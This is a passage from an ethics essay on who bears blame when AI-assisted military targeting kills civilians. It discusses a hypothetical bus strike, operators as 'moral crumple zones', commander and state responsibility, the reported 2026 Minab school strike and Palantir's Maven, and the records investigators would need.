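The bus strike as first described has no such gap, because the integrator knew enough to prevent it. If testing had been thorough, and an unusual paint pattern had fooled everyone even though the operator had three minutes and the full video, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The strike would then be an accident, and soldiers made such mistakes long before AI.

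The case is more troubling when there is no integrator. The developer knows about the error in dust but not where the unit works, and the unit, which knows about the dust, doesn't know about the error. Nobody is clearly reckless, although together they know enough to save the passengers. The official who approved the software without making sure the two groups spoke may have been negligent, so the responsibility gap is often narrower than it first appears. Some gap may remain, because several small faults can together cause 14 deaths without anyone deserving blame in proportion.

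### When the operator absorbs the blame

The opposite danger is that everyone agrees too quickly to blame the nearest operator for a system she only partly controlled. Elish, whose work Devitt uses, calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, because she can absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. According to a history she quotes, the military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved. MSF asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer. The example is an imperfect fit because the 12 included a general officer as well as the aircrew and special forces on the ground.

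In the bus strike, an investigator would find a recommendation and the operator's approval in the log. Punishing her would leave her replacement with the same cropped image and the same ten seconds to decide. But excusing every operator automatically would also be wrong. One fair check would be to give 20 trained operators the same recommendation, mixed in with other recommendations, on the same screen and with the same deadline. If 18 approved it, her approval would be weak evidence of personal fault. If only two did, she was probably careless, unless she had been unusually tired or overloaded that day.

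### Commanders and states

A common reply to both worries is that commanders and states remain answerable whatever the operator knew. Both the British and American rules described earlier keep responsibility with people. In Miller's account, commanders should also understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limits, restrict where and when it operates, and add controls or supervision where there are many civilians. On this view, the commander may have failed by not knowing about the problem with buses.

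States also answer for what their armed forces do and may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. Crawford holds military organisations morally responsible as well. Devitt adopts this view as a premise but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame.

The reply helps the families of the bus passengers by giving them someone to claim against, but it does not settle who deserves blame. If the integrator had assured the commander that the software worked in dust, punishing the commander could make him the crumple zone instead. The state could also pay compensation and keep using the same screen. The reply has little practical effect if the state will not acknowledge the strike or disclose what happened.

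### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is still no final count of the dead. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 people (120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Bloomberg reported at least 123 children killed.

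Strong evidence indicates that American forces carried out the strike. Amnesty International concluded in March that they had, and that American forces had not taken all feasible precautions. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack. A UN fact-finding mission also attributed the strike to the United States in September. The U.S. government has not formally accepted responsibility.

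The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound nearby. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the Americans relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the United States had acted recklessly, which is more serious than negligence. The report is not legally binding, and the State Department rejected it.

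President Donald Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Even if that is true, the attack could still have been reckless.

#### What part AI played

Most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg. They said faulty intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

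The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By the time of the attack, it had its own walls, entrances and playground, but American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The outlet stresses that the available reporting does not show that AI independently decided to attack the school.

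American planners were using the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps prioritise targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built tools to re-check intelligence and flag inconsistencies.

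If these accounts are right, Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on a check it did not perform. An assessor who tested only the software would have missed the users' mistake. The unconnected 2019 record also supports the argument about integrators, since the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

The old database entry could have misled planners even without AI. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets earlier, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

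#### What remains unknown

The Straits Times reported in October that the investigation into the Iran school strike had been almost complete for months, although the Pentagon said it was still under way (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). CNN had separately reported that the military delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report.

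The public therefore does not know:

- whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed one that people had already chosen;
- what Maven's users could see about the age of the imagery and the database entry;
- who approved the target, how long they had and whether anyone objected;
- how the reported intelligence about a senior commander relates to the old database entry;
- whether the same people would have caught the mistake without AI or with more time.

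These gaps make individual blame harder to establish. The UN mission attributed awareness of a substantial risk to the United States as a whole. A court trying one officer would have to establish what that officer knew, and the analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 may never have spoken to the people who approved the strike. In late November, an Iranian court held the first hearing in a civil case in which victims' families are seeking compensation from the United States. A judgment in their favor may not identify who made the mistake.

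### Records for reconstructing a decision

Investigators of either strike would need records of the whole team's work, including events long before the attack.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The exact software version and settings | Whether investigators can reproduce the recommendation |
| Images and database entries, with their dates and sources | Whether the information was out of date |
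| A recording of the screen | What the operator saw, including any warnings |
| Times of each recommendation, check and approval, with the length of the queue | Whether she had time to check |
| Her earlier acceptances and rejections, including planted errors | Whether she usually caught mistakes |
| Orders on pace, staffing and permissions | What the commander controlled |
| Messages, objections and notes in other systems | Who knew about the problem |
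| Test reports, training records and lists of who received them | What the developer and integrator passed on |
| Legal advice, the estimate of civilian harm and the final approval | What the commander expected when he ordered the attack |
| Imagery and reports from after the strike | What the attack hit and whom it harmed |

A log of approvals is not enough. Devitt notes that Palantir has marketed another of its products, an AI platform for defence, partly by promoting its secure digital record of what operators and AI do. But the public material she examined did not explain how operators could verify the language model's output. In the bus strike, such a record would prove that the operator approved the target, but it could prove that the image was blurred only if it included the image.

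Interviews can add what the software did not record. Devitt proposes asking operators when they felt responsible, able to decide and free to use their own judgement. But after a fatal mistake, hindsight and fear of punishment may affect their answers. The questions are probably more useful in exercises, where the army can still change the screen or the deadline.

Someone outside the unit's chain of command should keep a copy of the records, because the commander who set the pace has an interest in how others judge it. The army must also keep old versions of the software. If engineers retrain the detector the night after the strike and discard the previous version, investigators cannot test how that version responds to the bus.
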